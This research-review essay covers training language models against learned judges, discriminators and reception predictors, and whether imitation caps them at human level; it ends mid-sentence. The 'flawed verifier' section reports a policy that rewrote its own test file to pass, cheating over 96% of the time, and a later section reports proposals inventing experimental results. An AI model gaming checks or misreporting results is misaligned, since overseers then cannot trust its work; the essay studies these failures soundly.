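GSM8K, one of the datasets, consists of school mathematics problems with worked solutions by people. After this training with a critic that judged the reasoning once, at the end, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters answered 85.8% correctly, compared with 70.1% after fine-tuning on the same solutions. With a critic that judged every token, it reached only 38.4%. Across three models and three datasets, the best version for each combination beat fine-tuning in seven of nine cases, though picking the best of three versions overstates the method's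 advantage.

Fanconi and colleagues describe their labels as verifier-free because they are made by comparing the policy's answer only with the expert's. But when a problem has one short correct answer, checking whether the policy agrees with a reliable expert is nearly the same as checking whether it is correct. The method would be harder to apply to essays or programs, because two good ones rarely match.

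### Adding a verifier

Damani and colleagues start from the opposite situation, in which a verifier exists but checks only part of what people want. Their method, VARL, was published in July 2026. It pays the policy

reward = V × D,

where V is 1 if the output passes the verifier and 0 if it fails, and D is the discriminator's probability that the output is human. An output that fails earns nothing, however human it looks. The discriminator therefore trains only on policy outputs that passed, so it spends no effort on recognising obvious failures.

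The average reward is the share of outputs that pass, multiplied by the average D of those that do. Damani and colleagues argue that this reward puts correctness first. That is true for each output, but a policy can still raise its average reward by giving up some correctness. A policy that always passes with outputs whose D is 0.05 gets an average reward of 0.05, while one that passes 20% of the time with outputs whose D is 0.50 gets 0.10.

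Using D itself as the reward also ensures that passing never earns less than failing, because a failed answer earns 0 and D is never negative. Earlier work often used the logarithm of D/(1 − D), which equals log(h/p) for an ideal discriminator. With that reward, a policy that always gives the rare answer would earn log 0.01, or −4.6, for an answer that passes, so it would do better to fail.

How much the verifier helps an unusual answer depends on which other answers pass. If only the rare answer in the example passes, the policy moves towards it, although the reward of 0.01 is a weak training signal. If the common answer also passes, the discriminator pushes the policy to give the two answers in the same proportions as humans do. The policy then gives the common answer about 98% of the time, even though the rare one is much better.

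VARL's other main feature is a filter on the discriminator's input. The developers choose which aspects of an output to compare and hide the rest. In the block-stacking example, using the verifier without the filter means the robot earns nothing for failing, but it also earns nothing for stacking slowly, because D is 0 for slow stacking. If the filter hides the time taken and leaves only the finished pile, a robot that always succeeds scores 0.95/(0.95 + 1), or 0.49. The developers' choice therefore determines which departures from human behaviour reduce the reward.

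#### Bug fixing

The bug-fixing experiment used faulty programs from coding competitions, each with a human correction and a set of tests. It used 22,000 examples for training and 500 for testing. The discriminator received the problem, the faulty program and the corrected one, but not the reasoning that the policy generated beforehand.

VARL raised the share of programs that passed all tests from 50% to 65%, about the same as training with the verifier alone. But the policy trained only with the verifier tended to fix bugs by rewriting the whole program, despite instructions not to. The policy trained with VARL made edits about as small as the human ones.

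One program contained two mistakes. It stored the result of a Python sorting command that returns nothing, and it used a bitwise operator where it needed exponentiation. A model fine-tuned on human corrections fixed the exponentiation but not the sorting. The verifier-trained model rewrote the whole program, and the new version was also wrong. VARL changed only the few lines that needed changing.

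Damani and colleagues treat small edits as better because programmers can recognise their own code afterwards. That is plausible, but they did not ask any programmers. A rewrite that improved a clumsy program would also look unlike a human correction, so the discriminator would give it a lower score.

#### Stories

For stories, the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite served as the verifier and judged whether the policy's story was better than a human one. Its preference is a learned judgment, so it is not a verifier in the strict sense. A stronger model, GPT-5.5, did the final evaluation.

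VARL's win rate against human stories rose from 2% to 22%. Training on the Gemini judge alone gave a slightly higher win rate but much less varied stories. More than half of them had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of the human stories, and about 30% were overwritten, compared with almost none of the human stories.

The formula shows how a discriminator counteracts this. If tone were the only feature, and 50% of the policy's stories were ominous compared with 10% of the human ones, an ominous story would score 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or 0.17. Any other story would score 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5), or 0.64, so the policy would score higher by writing fewer ominous stories. A judge that reads one story at a time cannot detect that the policy has written much the same story a hundred times. However, the discriminator also gives an excellent ominous story a low score because so many of the policy's other stories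 are ominous.

The discriminator in this experiment read Gemini's short notes on each story's plot, characters, coherence, style and originality instead of the story itself. When the researchers gave it the full text, it relied heavily on length. The policy's stories then grew and shrank as the two models adjusted to each other, and the reward was lower. Using notes prevented this, but they included Gemini's assessment of how coherent and original each story was, so the discriminator was comparing judgments of quality as well as style.

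#### A flawed verifier

In the last experiment, the policy had to solve an arithmetic puzzle and return two files, one with its solution and one with the test for that solution. The verifier ran the returned test file, so the policy could pass by rewriting the test. The demonstrations came from OpenAI's o4-mini model, not from people, and 10% of them used this cheat.

A policy trained on this verifier alone soon stopped doing the arithmetic and rewrote the test instead. Even with a penalty on KL divergence from the fine-tuned starting model, the policy cheated more than 96% of the time at every penalty strength tested. With VARL, cheating fell to 1%, and the share of puzzles the policy actually solved rose from 20% to 60%.

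Cheating did increase briefly, around the 30th training step, and then fell back. Damani and colleagues suggest that the discriminator had learned to associate cheating with the policy. The formula is consistent with this. If 10% of the demonstrations cheat and the policy always does, cheating scores 0.1/(0.1 + 1), or 0.09, and honest work scores 1. But the score for cheating rises as the policy cheats less, and once the policy cheats less often than the demonstrators, cheating scores higher than honest work. An ideal discriminator would therefore have allowed much more cheating than the 1% observed, and this result may not carry over to demonstrators who cheat more often or less conspicuously.

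Multiplying V and D was important here. When the researchers added them instead, a cheating output still earned 1 from the verifier, even if its discriminator score was near zero. In bug fixing, however, adding worked about as well as multiplying.

VARL also needed several safeguards to remain stable. For example, the researchers stopped updating the discriminator whenever it classified at least 80% of the newest outputs correctly. A discriminator that was almost always right would score nearly all of the policy's outputs close to 0, so the policy could not learn from the scores which outputs were better.

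### Resemblance and correctness

Damani and colleagues also trained policies on the discriminator's score alone. In bug fixing, the policy learned to make small edits like a person's but did not get better at fixing bugs.

This is surprising at first, because the human corrections were presumably almost all right and about half of the policy's were wrong, so correctness should have been an excellent clue. A discriminator that could recognise wrong corrections would have used them to identify the policy, and its score would have worked as a verifier. The discriminator seems instead to have relied on clues that were easier to find, such as the size of an edit, which is visible in the text. Finding out that an edit is wrong may require running the program.

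In *Escaping the Verifier*, training against a critic made policies much more accurate, which seems to contradict this finding. The tasks partly explain the difference, because checking that an expression equals 24, as in Countdown, is much easier than checking a program. On Countdown, the 1.5-billion-parameter model was 3.3 percentage points less accurate when trained against the critic than when trained with a verifier. The gap was 9.6 points on DeepMath, where checking an answer can be as hard as finding it.

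But the tasks cannot explain all of it, because the flawed-verifier experiment used nearly the same arithmetic puzzle, and the discriminator alone produced no meaningful gain in accuracy there either.

A more likely explanation is that the two papers' discriminators did different jobs. VARL's discriminator is a language model with an added layer that outputs a probability without any written reasoning. The critic in *Escaping the Verifier* works through the problem first. Its instructions for the mathematical tasks are to compare the two answers and "determine which one is correct", and they do not mention telling an expert from a machine. In one published example, it calculates that the first expression equals 24 and the second 87, and picks the first. In another, it solves an integral and picks the answer that matches its own.

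The critic also receives only the final answers, the expert's next to the policy's. An answer such as "π" has hardly any style to recognise. If the two answers are identical, the critic can declare a tie without any mathematical ability, which rewards the policy for matching the expert.

Cai and colleagues tested some of these features separately on DeepMath with the smallest model. The full method reached 41.3%. Without written reasoning, the critic declared a tie every time and accuracy was 35.9%, about the same as the 35.7% from fine-tuning. When the critic judged single answers instead of pairs, accuracy was 36.9%. These results suggest that the critic raised accuracy largely because it could check answers. This is still an inference, because no experiment has compared the two kinds of discriminator using the same task, starting model and demonstrations.

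On this reading, *Escaping the Verifier* shows that expert answers can train a model to verify, at least when checking is within the model's ability, but not that resembling expert answers leads to correctness. The distinction affects how fairly the judge treats unusual work. Many different expressions can make 24, and a critic that does the arithmetic has no reason to mark one down because experts seldom write it, but an ideal discriminator would mark it down.

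Training could still push the critic back towards judging resemblance, because it is told to judge correctness but rewarded for picking the expert's answer. While the policy makes many mistakes, the expert's answer is usually the correct one. Once most of the policy's answers are correct, the critic gets 1 point for recognising the expert's answer by a habit of spacing or notation, but only 0.55 for calling a tie because both answers are correct. This is more of a risk with programs and poems than with short answers, which have little room for such habits.

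For the poems, there is no way to tell whether the critic learned to recognise good poetry or merely human poetry. Its instructions describe it as an expert critic and professor of creative writing, but its reasoning in the one published example is so vague that it could have supported either poem. GPT-5 preferred the trained policy's poems to the human ones a quarter of the time, up from almost never. But the policy began as a much worse poet than the people it was learning from, so either kind of critic would have improved its poems. The two kinds would differ on a good poem unlike anything in the collection.

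## Predicting how people would receive an output

A judge trained only on human poems may learn to recognise human poetry instead of good poetry. Reception data can avoid this problem, because the labels come from readers' reactions. The judge learns to pick which of two human outputs was better received, as in Raychev and colleagues' work on Reddit stories. Researchers then treat its choices between machine outputs as predictions of how people would receive them.

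In the example with three answers, a judge of this kind can rank the rare answer first if readers recognise it as the best. But the judge has little data to learn this from, because only about 4% of the pairs of differing human answers include the rare answer.

### From comparisons to scores

The Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have used since 1952, turns such comparisons into scores. Each output has a score r, and the probability that people prefer output A to output B is

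P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the difference is 1 and the predicted probability that A wins is 1/(1 + 0.37), or 73%. Training compares this prediction with what readers did. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual winner, which is 0.31 if A won and 1.31 if B won. Lowering the average penalty over many pairs raises the scores of well-received outputs and lowers the others.

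Once trained, the model scores one output at a time, so it can score a machine-written story that no reader has compared with another. Only the differences between scores are meaningful, because adding 10 to every score would leave every probability unchanged. The formula also places all outputs on a single scale, so if half of the readers love a story and the other half hate it, the model learns to give it an average score.

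### Stories and Reddit votes

LitBench, Fein and colleagues' collection of Reddit story pairs, has 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 for testing. All the test stories are from 2023 or later.

Raw votes make poor labels, so the researchers dropped stories with fewer than ten votes and pairs in which the votes differed by less than 25%. They also kept only pairs in which the later story won, because earlier stories had more time to collect votes. The longer story still won in 65% of the remaining pairs, so the researchers removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often.

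These rules mattered more than the amount of data. Small judges trained on pairs chosen without regard to posting time levelled off at 65% accuracy on the test set. Those trained without the length correction reached 70% and mostly picked the longer story. Both training sets had at least nine times as many pairs as LitBench.

The best Bradley-Terry judge, built on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, agreed with the votes on 78% of test pairs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best general-purpose model not trained on the votes, reached 73%, and small models without that training scored around 60% or below. The general-purpose models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. Training a judge to write out its reasoning before choosing lowered accuracy to 72%. That judge learned to reproduce explanations written by GPT-4.1, and those explanations may not describe why Reddit users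 vote as they do.

To find out what voters preferred, Fein and colleagues also fitted a simple model to 32 automatically discovered features of the pairs, and it predicted 61% of the results. Stories did better when they included a character's inner thoughts, dark humour or remarks about their own storytelling, and worse when they interrupted the plot to explain an invented world. Some of these features are plausible signs of good writing, while others may reflect the taste of one forum.

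### Papers and citations

*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied the same approach to research, using citations instead of votes. The paper defines a paper's potential impact as the number of citations it is expected to receive over all future years, and scientific taste as the ability to recognise and propose ideas with high potential impact. It cites the philosopher David Hume's argument that a standard of taste can emerge from the joint verdict of qualified judges. Citations are a rough version of such a verdict, since researchers also cite programs simply because they used them.

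They trained their judge, Scientific Judge, on 720,341 pairs of papers from the preprint server arXiv, 83% of them in physics. Both papers in a pair came from the same subfield and about the same time. The winner was the paper with more citations, and its lead had to be at least 8 citations and at least 30% of its own count. A pair with 20 and 12 citations would qualify, but one with 100 and 75 would not.

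The judge reads the titles, abstracts and publication dates of the two papers, reasons in writing, and answers A or B. It doesn't use the Bradley-Terry formula. In training, it makes eight attempts at each pair and earns 1 point for each correct answer. Training then increases the probability of the attempts that scored above the average of the eight.

For the main test, the researchers used 1,000 pairs of papers that the judge had not trained on. In each pair, one paper had at least twice as many citations as the other and at least 32 more, so the difference was clearer than in many of the training pairs. The researchers showed the judge each pair in both orders and counted it as correct only if it picked the more-cited paper both times. Random guessing would score 25%, and always picking the first paper would score zero.

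The best judge, a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, reached 82.7% accuracy, ahead of every general-purpose model tested, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. Accuracy rose steadily with both the amount of training data and model size. The table also gives the best judge's results on other kinds of pairs.

| Test | Pairs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | 1,000 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
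| Papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Papers from September to December 2025 | 194 | 69.6% | 81.4% |
| Conference review scores | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |
| Biology preprints | 160 | 65.0% | 70.6% |

In the main test, the judge could sometimes use hindsight. When it compared two computer-vision papers from 2018, it wrote that one of them, on a software library called Open3D, had more than 10,000 citations by 2025. A language model can learn such facts from its original training text, but nobody has them for a new idea. The judge didn't have this advantage on the papers from late 2025, which appeared after the Qwen model's release, and its accuracy on them was almost the same. The researchers counted citations in July 2026, when these papers were less than a year old, so the test measures early attention, not lasting influence.

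The review-score result is the highest in the table, but the test was easy. It used submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Tong and colleagues removed papers on which the reviewers disagreed or were unsure, kept only the top and bottom 10% by average score, and paired high-scoring papers with low-scoring ones without matching topics. Half of the pairs differed by 6.1 points or more on a ten-point scale. In one published example, a theoretical paper on neural networks with a score of 10 was paired with a paper on Amharic word lists with a score of 0.

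To test whether training carries over to unseen fields, the researchers trained a separate 30-billion-parameter judge on computer science alone. Its accuracy rose from 64.4% to 70.9% in physics and from 79.9% to 83.3% in mathematics, so some of what predicts citations in computer science also predicts them elsewhere. The biology result, from the judge trained on all the arXiv fields, is weaker evidence because that judge improved by only nine correct pairs out of 160.

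### What the controls rule out

A judge can predict citations without assessing the idea. Famous authors, well-known laboratories and fashionable topics attract citations, and an abstract can reveal all three even without a list of authors.

Tong and colleagues tested this with two more sets of pairs. In 541 pairs, both papers were linked to the same computer-science professor and came from the same subfield and three-month period. In another 245, the two abstracts were unusually similar in topic, as measured by a separate language model. Training still improved accuracy by 8.3 to 11.8 percentage points across both sets and two sizes of judge, so neither an author's reputation nor a broad difference in topic can explain the whole improvement.

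Reputation and topic may explain part of the judges' improvement. On the main test, the same two judges had improved by 13.0 and 19.2 points. The controlled pairs also differ from the main ones in other ways, so the drop in improvement doesn't measure how much of those gains came from reputation and topic.

The judge's written reasoning often mentions such cues, although a model's explanation isn't always the real cause of its answer. The judge correctly predicted that Google's report on its Gemini 2.5 models would beat a paper on extracting information from documents, and gave the "brand power" of Gemini as one reason. It also preferred a report on training a language model over a formally verified method from a smaller field, partly because the first topic was "trending". These are sensible reasons for predicting citations but poor reasons for calling one idea better than another.

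A laboratory's reputation should matter less for a machine's idea, which has no famous laboratory behind it. The effect of fashion is harder to exclude because even when two papers are on similar topics, only one may use the year's most popular method. A system that proposes ideas can add that method to any of its proposals.

All of these controls compare human papers with each other, so they cannot establish whether a feature that predicts success in human-written abstracts also predicts it in machine-written ones.

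Suppose half of the ideas researchers try succeed, and 90% of the papers on successful ideas contain the claim that a new method greatly improves on earlier ones. Suppose only 10% of the papers on unsuccessful ideas contain it, because researchers are reluctant to claim results they didn't get. Among human papers with the claim, the share with a successful idea is 0.45/(0.45 + 0.05), or 90%. A language model that writes abstracts without running experiments can make the claim every time. If it does, and 20% of its ideas would succeed, an idea presented with the claim still has a 20% chance of success, but a judge trained on the human papers would put the chance at 90%.

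These numbers are invented, but the essay scorer e-rater made the same kind of error when it overrated machine-written essays because their sentences were fluent. Scientific Judge also has a gap in its training data. Many failed ideas never become papers, so citation counts mostly compare ideas that led to a finished study. A judge trained on those counts gets little training in recognising ideas that won't work.

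### Machine-written essays and stories

Essay scoring provides the clearest measurement of this problem, because trained raters have marked both human and machine essays on the same scale. On human essays, e-rater is a very good substitute for a human rater. *Validity Arguments For Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) compared its scores with human ratings of 569 GRE essays. Agreement was 0.88 on a measure where 1 is perfect, 0 is chance, and large disagreements count more than small ones. GPT-4's agreement with the human ratings was 0.76. E-rater's median score equalled the human rating at every level except 6, the highest.

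When e-rater gives a human essay a 4, a human rater would usually give it about a 4 too. Zhong and colleagues found in *AI-generated Essays* (2024) that this doesn't hold for machine essays. Human raters gave 32% of an early Llama model's essays a 1, while e-rater gave 44% of that model's essays a 4.

Fein and colleagues tested whether readers agreed with the Bradley-Terry judge about stories. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the judge picked the best and the worst for each prompt. Then 46 crowdworkers compared the two, with 10 to 13 people reading each pair. They chose the one the judge had rated best 56.4% of the time.

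The paper takes this as confirmation that the judge works on machine stories. The result is better than chance, but not by much, given that the judge had chosen the two most extreme stories out of 64. It isn't directly comparable with the judge's 78% on human stories, where the correct answer combined many people's votes, because this test counted every individual choice and individual readers often disagree. Stories by similar models on the same prompt may also differ less in quality than stories by different people.

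In a harder test, reported in an appendix to the same paper, Fein and colleagues ran their best judge on five existing sets of writing comparisons, most of them involving text by language models. The judge's accuracy was between 47% and 54% on four of the sets and 67% on the fifth. Over all 4,736 comparisons, its accuracy was 52%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Besides the change of author, another possible cause is that many of these comparisons are between drafts of the same text before and after editing, while LitBench compares whole stories by different people. A judge that has learned to favor clever twists can't use that to choose between two drafts with the same twist. But developers who want to improve a machine's writing often have to choose between versions that are just as similar.

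### Rewarding ideas that nobody has tried

Tong and colleagues also used their judge to train a policy, Scientific Thinker, to propose research ideas. The policy reads the title and abstract of a highly cited paper from 2025 and writes eight proposals for follow-up studies, each with a title and abstract. A smaller version of the judge, with 4 billion parameters and 77.3% accuracy on the main test, then compares the proposals in all 28 possible pairs. Each proposal's reward is the share of its seven comparisons that it wins.

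This design reduces the advantage of a fashionable topic, because all eight proposals start from the same paper. Some advantage remains, because the instructions let the policy move to other problems.

The researchers compared the trained policy's proposals with those of the same model before training, using 200 papers as starting points. GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro each predicted which proposal would get more citations, and the majority vote determined the winner. The trained version of a 30-billion-parameter model won 81.5% of the time, and 83.0% of the time on 200 papers published after those used in training.

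No human expert took part in this evaluation, and nobody tried out any of the ideas, a limitation that the paper acknowledges. To support the method, Tong and colleagues report that the same three-model vote picked the more cited paper in 84.4% of their benchmark's pairs. But those were pairs of human papers, so the check depends on the same assumption as the judge itself, that what holds for human work also holds for machine outputs.

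One comparison in the paper suggests that citations account for only part of the improvement. When the researchers took the reward from the 4-billion-parameter model before it was trained on citations, the policy still won 73.0% of its contests, 23 points above the 50% expected with no improvement. Citation training added another 8.5 points. Some of the 23-point gain may be real improvement, and some may come from preferences that language models share.

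The published examples illustrate both possibilities. Given a paper on the limits of a popular training method, the trained policy proposed rewarding a model for exploring unlikely solutions that might still be correct. This idea is reasonable and simpler to try than the untrained model's proposal, which involved changing an earlier stage of training. GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 preferred the trained policy's idea because it was easier to adopt. Gemini 3 Pro called it "more elegant" and "better-branded".

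Both abstracts also report successful experiments in mathematics, programming or logic that never took place. The policy was instructed to write an abstract like one in a typical academic paper, which would include results. Because both models invented results, this doesn't explain why the trained one won. But the judges were comparing descriptions of imaginary successes, much as in the invented example above.

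### Carrying out the ideas

People can tell whether an idea works only by trying it. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) reviews studies which found that language models can produce ideas that seem highly novel but are often less feasible or less well grounded than human ones. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) measured what happens when researchers carry out both human and model ideas.

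The study used ideas from an earlier experiment, in which experts had rated proposals for new ways of prompting language models without knowing which came from people and which from a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each of 43 researchers received a random idea on a topic they had chosen. Nineteen received a human idea and 24 an AI one. They spent an average of 103 hours testing the idea and wrote a short paper. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. Another 58 experts reviewed the papers and code, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

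The table gives the average scores out of 10 before and after the work.

| Score | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures when judged as proposals, but lower on all four after the experiments. The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more on every measure, but the final difference between the two groups was not statistically significant when each idea counted once. The study is therefore good evidence that proposals made the AI ideas look better than they were, but only weak evidence that the human ideas were better in the end.

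The reviewers' comments help explain the change. Before the experiments, they often had to assume that a method would work. One wrote of an AI idea, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper". Afterwards, almost all of them discussed the actual results, and they noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements that they had overlooked in the proposals.

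Some AI proposals also scored higher because they promised expensive human evaluations. One planned to have native speakers of several languages and cultural experts rate a model's answers, which reviewers found exciting. The researcher who carried it out used a language model to rate the answers instead, and a reviewer then criticised the paper for lacking human evaluation. Researchers made this kind of substitution for six of the AI ideas and none of the human ones. When Si and colleagues left these six out, the AI ideas' scores still fell significantly more than those of the human ideas.

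Differences in effort could have contributed. The researchers spent an average of 113 hours on each human idea and 94 on each AI idea, but reviewers rated the two groups equally on code quality and nearly equally on how closely they followed the original idea.

Human experts, not a learned reference, scored the proposals, which makes the result more worrying for a judge trained on reception. Even a perfect prediction of the experts' first scores would have ranked the AI ideas higher. Within each group, the scores before the experiments were mostly only weakly related to the scores afterwards. The AI ideas that had seemed most exciting tended to end up among the less exciting ones.

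Scientific Judge learned from citations of finished papers, which depend partly on results, so it isn't simply a copy of such reviewers. But like them, it has no results to read when it judges a new proposal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an old model by now, and a newer one might propose ideas that survive testing better. The study also covers only one kind of research. The difficulty of judging an idea from its description still applies to newer systems.

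Si and colleagues suggest training reward models on the outcomes of experiments, for example on papers whose results are known. This would teach a judge more about what works than citations do, but most of those papers would still describe human ideas that somebody thought were worth trying and then publishing. To learn how machine ideas turn out, a judge would need many examples that people or reliable AI systems had carried out, including the failures. Carrying out the 43 projects in this study took about 4,400 hours.

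## Whether imitation limits the judge to human level

A judge that learned from people's work or verdicts may also have learned those people's limits. The term "imitation ceiling" covers three claims, and each needs a different argument.

One claim is that a model that learns by imitating people cannot produce better work than they do, because training pushes the model to match its sources, and a model that matched them perfectly would be exactly as good as they are.

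A reward for resembling human work cannot favour anything better than that work. Likelihood is highest for the most expected output, and the ideal discriminator gives its highest average score to a policy that produces each kind of output as often as people do. If the human work comes from experts rather than ordinary people, the best a policy can do under this reward is match the experts.

The claim about recognition is that a judge trained on human work cannot recognise when an output is better than that work. Its training data contains few examples of better work, and recognising a good answer may take the same skill as finding one. Of the claims, this one matters most for a learned reference, because a judge that can recognise better work can reward it without being able to produce it.

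The claim about reward holds for any score that measures only resemblance, but the claims about production and recognition depend on the sources, the task and how people use the model.

### Why a perfect imitator cannot beat its best source

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, proved a version of the claim about production. Their setting has several sources, such as chess players, each with its own policy. A source chosen at random answers each question in the training data. The model has unlimited data and learns to make its average surprise as low as possible, so it ends up giving each answer the average of the probabilities that the sources give it. Its reward is then an average too:

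reward of the imitator = (reward of source 1 + … + reward of source k) / k.

An average can't be larger than the largest number in it, so the imitator can't do better than its best source.

Suppose two players each find the best move in a position 40% of the time, but one otherwise makes blunder A and the other makes blunder B. A model that perfectly imitates both plays the best move 40% of the time and each blunder 30% of the time, so it is no better than they are. But the best move is now the most probable one, which it wasn't for either player. If the model always plays its most probable move, it will therefore play the best move every time.

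Developers control this choice with a setting called temperature. A temperature of T raises each of a language model's probabilities to the power 1/T and rescales them to add up to 100%. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. As the temperature approaches zero, the most probable answer gets nearly all of the probability, and Zhang, Zhu and colleagues show that this amounts to a vote among the sources. At a low enough temperature, the model outperforms the best source if the answers that win these votes are better, on average, than that source's answers.

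The vote works well when the sources make different mistakes. Suppose ten players face a position with 20 legal moves, and one knows the right move while the other nine choose at random. The right move gets 14.5% of the probability, 10% from the player who knows it and 4.5% from the others' guesses. Every other move gets 4.5%, so the right move wins even though only one player in ten knows it. But if the other nine had all learned the same wrong move from a popular book, that move would win with 90%.

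In the example with three answers, the vote picks the common answer and raises quality from 4.26 to 5. A temperature of 0.5 raises it to 4.41. The rare answer is worth 9, but a temperature of 0.5 cuts its probability from 1% to 0.02%, and a vote never picks it.

In this example, if each person gives the rare answer 1% of the time, everyone averages 4.26 and the vote beats them all. But if one person in a hundred always gives it, that person averages 9, and the vote does much worse. The vote can also score below the average. If the common and weak answers swapped shares, the average would be 3.84, but the vote would pick the weak answer, worth 3.

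### Chess models that beat their sources

To test the theory, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues trained three small language models on human games from the chess server Lichess. The first trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, the second up to 1300 and the third up to 1500. The training data gave each game as a list of moves, without the rules, the board positions or the players' ratings. Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, at three levels of strength. A model lost the game if it couldn't produce a legal move in five attempts.

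At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. They outplayed the players they were trained on only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. On the Elo scale, a 500-point lead corresponds to an expected score of about 95%, so the gain was large for the model trained on the weaker group.

Much of the gain came from a small number of positions. The researchers used Stockfish to estimate how lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 changed the 1000-rated model's chance of winning. On average, it rose by only 2.15 percentage points, from 37.80% to 39.95%, but in some positions it rose by more than 5 points. The model also chose Stockfish's preferred move 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6%. A weak player may play sensibly for most of a game and then lose it with one blunder. Other players would blunder in different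 positions, so the vote removes many of these mistakes.

The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues think this is because the stronger players' moves were less diverse. In positions that came up more than 100 times, players' choices were spread less evenly over the legal moves as the rating limit rose. On this explanation, a 1000-rated player is like a 1500-rated player who makes many random errors, but the errors that separate 1500-rated players from 2000-rated ones would be mostly shared, so a vote would not remove them.

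The evidence for this explanation is limited. It comes from comparing only three sets of games, and the measure leaves out most of the middle of the game because most positions after about the 16th move occur just once. A network with 50 million parameters, playing without a board, might also be unable to get much beyond a rating of 1500 whatever games it learned from, and the experiment doesn't rule this out.

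Even where the vote succeeded, it only removed errors. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues caution that this is not evidence that a model can find solutions no human expert could devise. A vote among human players would not have chosen AlphaGo's move 37.

### Five ways an imitator can beat people

*An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Cunningham, 2023) uses a simple mathematical model to derive five ways an AI can beat people by imitating them: noise removal, specialisation, interpolation, priors and tacit knowledge. The paper is about models that answer questions, but most of the five could also help a judge.

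A single reader's vote depends partly on mood and taste. Training on thousands of votes can average out this noise and make a judge steadier than most of the voters. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, tested the extent of this effect using simulated experts and invented facts. Each of 100 experts knew only 20% of the facts and held false beliefs about the rest. A small language model trained on their writing answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it always gave its most probable answer. But the experts' errors were independent by design. If most readers overrate the same kind of plot, a judge trained on their votes will overrate it too.

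The proof assumes that every source is equally likely to answer every question, which isn't true when sources specialise. Lawyers, for example, write more about law than chemists do. Suppose a lawyer and a chemist each answer 90% of questions correctly in their own field and 30% in the other's, an average of 60%. If the person who knows a field writes 80% of the text about it, a plain imitator will answer 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78% correctly, which is better than either person's average, even without a vote. If the shares were reversed, the imitator would get 42%.

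Abreu and colleagues proved that an imitator of two such experts can beat both only if the better expert on a question also tends to write more about it. A judge can gain in the same way when the people who rate a work know its subject. Conference reviewers usually do, but anyone can vote on any story on a fiction forum.

Interpolation means combining what different people know. In Cunningham's model, each question has a list of features, and the answer is a weighted sum of them. For a judge, the features could describe a story, and the answer could be its quality. Say a plain version of a story deserves a 5. One reader gave a version with a better plot a 6, and another gave a version with better dialogue a 7. Neither has seen a version with both improvements. A model that learns from all these scores can infer that the plot adds 1 and the dialogue adds 2, and predict an 8 for the combined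 version, which is higher than any score in its training data.

So a judge trained on human verdicts can, in principle, recognise work better than any in its training data. Its prediction assumes that the improvements in plot and dialogue add up. If the new plot made the new dialogue sound absurd, the combined story might deserve a 4, and the judge would have had no examples to learn that from.

Abreu and colleagues found that combining knowledge is hard in practice. They asked a one-billion-parameter Llama model questions that required linking a fact known to one expert with a fact known to another. The model answered 34% correctly, compared with 20% for a shortcut based on which names and relations often appear together. When the model wrote out the intermediate step, its accuracy rose to over 60%.

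A model with better priors, the assumptions a learner brings to its data, could find a pattern in human records that people had missed, such as a cycle in observations of the planets. Whether it used the pattern would depend on the question. If we asked where Venus will be on a certain date, the model would answer as a person would. If we asked it to complete a record of where observers saw Venus, it might use the cycle. Similarly, a judge that predicts reviewers' scores should reproduce the reviewers' mistakes, while one that predicts the results of experiments could avoid them. In 2023, Cunningham knew of no clear example of a language model beating people in this way.

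Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use to make judgments but cannot put into words. Readers may recognise a moving story without being able to write one. A model that predicts their verdicts has learned some of this knowledge, and developers can use the model to search for outputs that readers would like. Cunningham's example is a system that learned to summarise from people's comparisons of summaries. People preferred its summaries to human ones 70% of the time, although the human writers may not have been aiming for the qualities the raters looked for.

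A judge with ordinary human taste can help a policy write better than people do, if people can recognise writing that is better than their own.

Cunningham also separates several meanings of superhuman. A model might make smaller errors than the average person or than the best person. The hardest standard is to beat the best answer anyone gives to each question. Reducing noise and combining specialists can get a model past the best single person, but the hardest standard requires interpolation, better priors or tacit knowledge. In the example with three answers, meeting that standard would mean finding an answer better than the rare one.

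For some tasks, a model can't surpass human judgment because that judgment defines the right answer. A sentence means what people take it to mean, so a model may interpret it more consistently than one reader does, but its interpretation can't be right if all readers disagree with it. The same limit applies to judging stories if a story's quality is what a panel of readers thinks of it. The limit doesn't apply to proofs and research ideas, because every reviewer can be wrong about them.

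### Whether recognising good work is easier than producing it

The main argument against a human-level limit on what the judge can recognise is that judging is easier than producing. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, distinguish factual, computational and aesthetic versions of this argument. Recognising a name is easier than recalling it. Checking the solution to a puzzle can take much less computation than finding it. People can recognise the brilliance of Shakespeare's prose without being able to write it, although nobody can measure this objectively.

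Researchers usually measure the difference by having a model choose among its own outputs. The generation-verification gap is

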